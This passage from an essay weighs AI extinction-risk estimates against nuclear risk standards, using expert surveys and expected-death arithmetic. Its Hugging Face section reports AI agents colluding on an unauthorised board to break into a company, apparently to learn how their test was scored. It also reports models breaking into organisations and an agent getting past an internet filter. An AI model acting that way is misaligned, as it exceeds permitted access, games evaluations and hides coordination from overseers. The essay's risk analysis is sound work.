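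The two probabilities happen to equal the two British limits for nuclear plants. If extinction has a one-in-a-million chance each year, each person's individual risk is also one in a million, which British regulators would call broadly acceptable at a reactor. But they wrote that limit for accidents that kill some people, and a person's individual risk is the same whether an accident would kill only them or the whole species. Neither measure includes the later generations who would never be born.

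The calculation is easy once somebody supplies p, but experts disagree about p more than they disagreed about reactors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known researchers and executives, from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10 to 25 per cent. These people did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe or have the same period in mind. The next table treats each figure as the chance of extinction within a century, with an equal chance every year:

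| Chance within a century | Yearly chance | Expected deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,950 | 4.2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 145 | 57 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 15 | 550 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 67,000. Even raising the estimate from 1 to 5 per cent takes AI's expected deaths from somewhat below the death toll on the roads to more than three times that toll. Any single figure for expected deaths would therefore depend on which experts the person announcing it believed.

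### Why the estimates differ so much

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 per cent. For one wording, the median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the estimate of expected deaths.

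Part of that probability may cover outcomes in which nobody dies. The survey grouped extinction with people permanently losing control of their future to AI, but those people could still be alive, so a death toll would count that loss of control as zero.

Some researchers also doubt that the survey answers mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Rasmussen's team had at least traced how a broken pipe could lead to a radiation death. Thomas Dietterich, another researcher, wanted a careful risk analysis instead of questions about how much to worry.

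*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This might mean that learning about the dangers makes people worry, or that worried people choose to learn about them, much as people who already think nuclear power is safe may choose careers in it.

Estimates for the next few years are high too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The researchers defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. If governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least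 a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

The study may have appealed most to people who already considered AI dangerous. The averages record what this panel believed, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

### What the nuclear dispute predicts

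Nobody has tested how the public would react to an official number for AI, so what follows is inference from the nuclear evidence.

Without an accident record, any low number should be hard to believe. As with a reactor, a small chance that the analysis is wrong can outweigh a tiny estimate. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of extinction at one in a million, but a reader gives a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,950, which is equivalent to a 5 per cent chance over a century. Her overall estimate is then about 6 in a million, which raises the expected deaths from 8,200 a year to about 50,000.

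Dread and lack of control would probably make the number matter less to the public than its author hopes. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million removes 99 per cent of the expected deaths, but the worst case is still that everybody dies. People who judged reactors by their worst accident might see little difference. This prediction is weaker for AI, because there is little survey evidence that most people judge AI by the possibility of extinction. Publishing a probability of extinction might even make people think about extinction more.

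A death toll would also leave out much of what people fear from AI. Germans rated surveillance of their private lives as riskier than the destruction of humanity. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted put competition between developers, concentration of power and false information among the five most severe risks, and all three could do great harm without killing many people. If an official figure covered only deaths, the public might see it as an attempt to avoid discussing these other harms.

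The public's response may also depend on who calculates the number. Developers know most about their systems, but only 23 per cent of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. If distrust had the same effect as it did with reactors, a low number from a developer would reassure few people. A high number might be more convincing, because a company seems to have little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. Some people could still take it as a boast about the product's power.

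### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested whether incidents need deaths to matter. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

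No deaths have been reported from the attack, so a count of past deaths would leave it out. But OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but according to Axios its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

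Other incidents also caused no known deaths. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that had got past a filter on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents probing American government websites.

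These responses fit the idea of a signal event, but they are weaker evidence about the public because companies and politicians made the decisions, possibly for several reasons. OpenAI, for instance, was also worried at the time about how well its next model could hack.

A forward-looking estimate of expected deaths could have reflected the break-in only through a change in its probabilities. If an analyst had responded by doubling the yearly chance of extinction from one in a million to two in a million, expected deaths would have risen by 8,200 a year. There is no agreed way to decide how much the break-in should change that probability.

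The attack also shows how easily an analyst could have underestimated the danger. Suppose she had given each agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack. If the agents had acted independently, she should have expected about one of the 1,200 to join, and could have ignored the possibility that 700 would. But they were exchanging messages, so one agent's behaviour could influence the rest, which reactor engineers would recognise as a common-mode failure.

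The break-in may or may not count as a "critical safety incident" under California's law. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents using a secret message board might qualify, but the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and it is arguable whether the exclusion also covers deceiving OpenAI.

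### When the experts' number is the frightening one

The comparison with nuclear power may fail because nuclear officials published small numbers to reassure people, whereas many of the best-known numbers for AI are alarming and come from people who study or build it. Noetel and Tegmark publish theirs to get stricter precautions. Evidence that small numbers did not make people accept reactors is little help in predicting whether large numbers would make them reject AI.

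People might not believe a high number. Americans surveyed in 2023 were on average close to neutral about whether AI is likely to cause extinction, and somebody who uses a chatbot to write letters may not believe that its makers see a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. But some laypeople give higher numbers than the experts do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent before it began, ten times the median in the survey of AI researchers. They had chosen to attend, so their answers show only that some people find such numbers believable.

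Some people might believe the number and resent that anyone tolerates the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump over a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. The driver asks permission, whereas an AI company that publishes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and carries on has told people about the risk without giving them a way to refuse it.

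If people reacted like that, they would not be disputing the estimate, so a more accurate one would not help. The nuclear surveys offer some support for this, because people saw the risks of reactors as involuntary and uncontrollable. But people were rating the technology, and the surveys did not measure anger at a company that admitted the danger.

### How much AI risk people say they would accept

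Chauncey Starr's question of how safe is safe enough has received little public discussion for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have mostly skipped the step of agreeing on a level of risk that society accepts. Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, conducted in 2025, is one of the few to ask directly. In it:

- 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation;
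- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI for 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay;
- half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The aviation standard is far stricter than it sounds. If extinction were AI's only danger, keeping expected deaths to 150 a year would require a yearly extinction risk of 150 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 55 million. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent, spread over a century, is 55 times that risk, so it cannot show that AI meets the standard. No existing method could confirm a probability that small. Respondents had probably not worked this out, and they could agree in a survey that a technology should be as safe as flying without giving anything up.

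Support for a ten-year delay is weak evidence of whether people judge AI risk by expected deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would prevent 369 million expected deaths, so somebody who cared only about the death toll could easily favour the delay, and somebody who dreaded AI would favour it too.

Half of the respondents refused a 1 per cent risk, which is more revealing. Take a person with 40 years left to live, and suppose the catastrophe would kill everybody. A 1 per cent chance of it reduces her life expectancy by 0.4 years, while the bargain adds nearly 20. Measured by Cohen's loss of life expectancy, she gains almost 50 times as much as she loses.

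Respondents might not have believed in the benefits, might have thought about people not yet born, or might have considered it wrong to gamble with everybody's lives for the sake of a longer life. An expected-death figure for people now alive would leave out all of these reasons. The answers might also reflect a poor grasp of small probabilities. A survey that offered each person several risks could help to find out which explanation is right.

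Noetel uses the results to argue for regulation, and a survey that described the benefits of AI more fully might have found more tolerance. A regulator still could not assume that the public would accept AI once its expected benefits outweighed its expected deaths.

### One number or a short profile

The alternative is to publish a few figures side by side. Here are two invented AI systems with the same expected deaths:

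| | Medical adviser | Research system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 820 | 820 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 820 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of more than 50 deaths in one incident | almost none | 1 in 10 million |
| Worst case | one death at a time | everybody |
| Source of the estimate | records of past deaths | experts' judgment |
| Plausible range of expected deaths | 700 to 950 | 8 to 82,000 |
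| Did the people at risk agree to it? | mostly | no |

A regulator given only a single number would treat the medical adviser and the research system alike. The profile shows that the adviser needs to make fewer mistakes, while the research system needs better evidence and perhaps permission from somebody other than its developer. A reader who cares only about deaths can also look at the first row of the profile and ignore the rest. She could not do this with an index like Fischhoff's, which combines deaths with dread.

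The profile would not settle which system is worse, because people would still have to weigh the rows against each other, and each side could quote just the row that supported its case. Someone dividing a fixed budget may need a ranking, and expected deaths are at least a clear place to start.

The 24 separate probabilities from Saeri and colleagues form a larger profile, and a single total would conceal much of it. Suppose 18 of the risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and the other six each have a 5 per cent chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶). If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster would count under every heading, it would be only 10 per cent. The risks do overlap, since an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons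 and dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows by how much.

Separate figures also show where precautions would help. With practical safeguards in place, the experts gave only 5 of the 24 risks, instead of 18, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent, and that a million deaths may not be equivalent to the other harms they count as catastrophic.

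MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That judgement depends on how the risk is measured. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected toll is 0.1 × 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 20,000 deaths a year. Spread across 8.2 billion people, the individual risk is about 1 in 410,000 a year. This is far below the British limit for unacceptable risk from a nuclear plant and slightly above the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.
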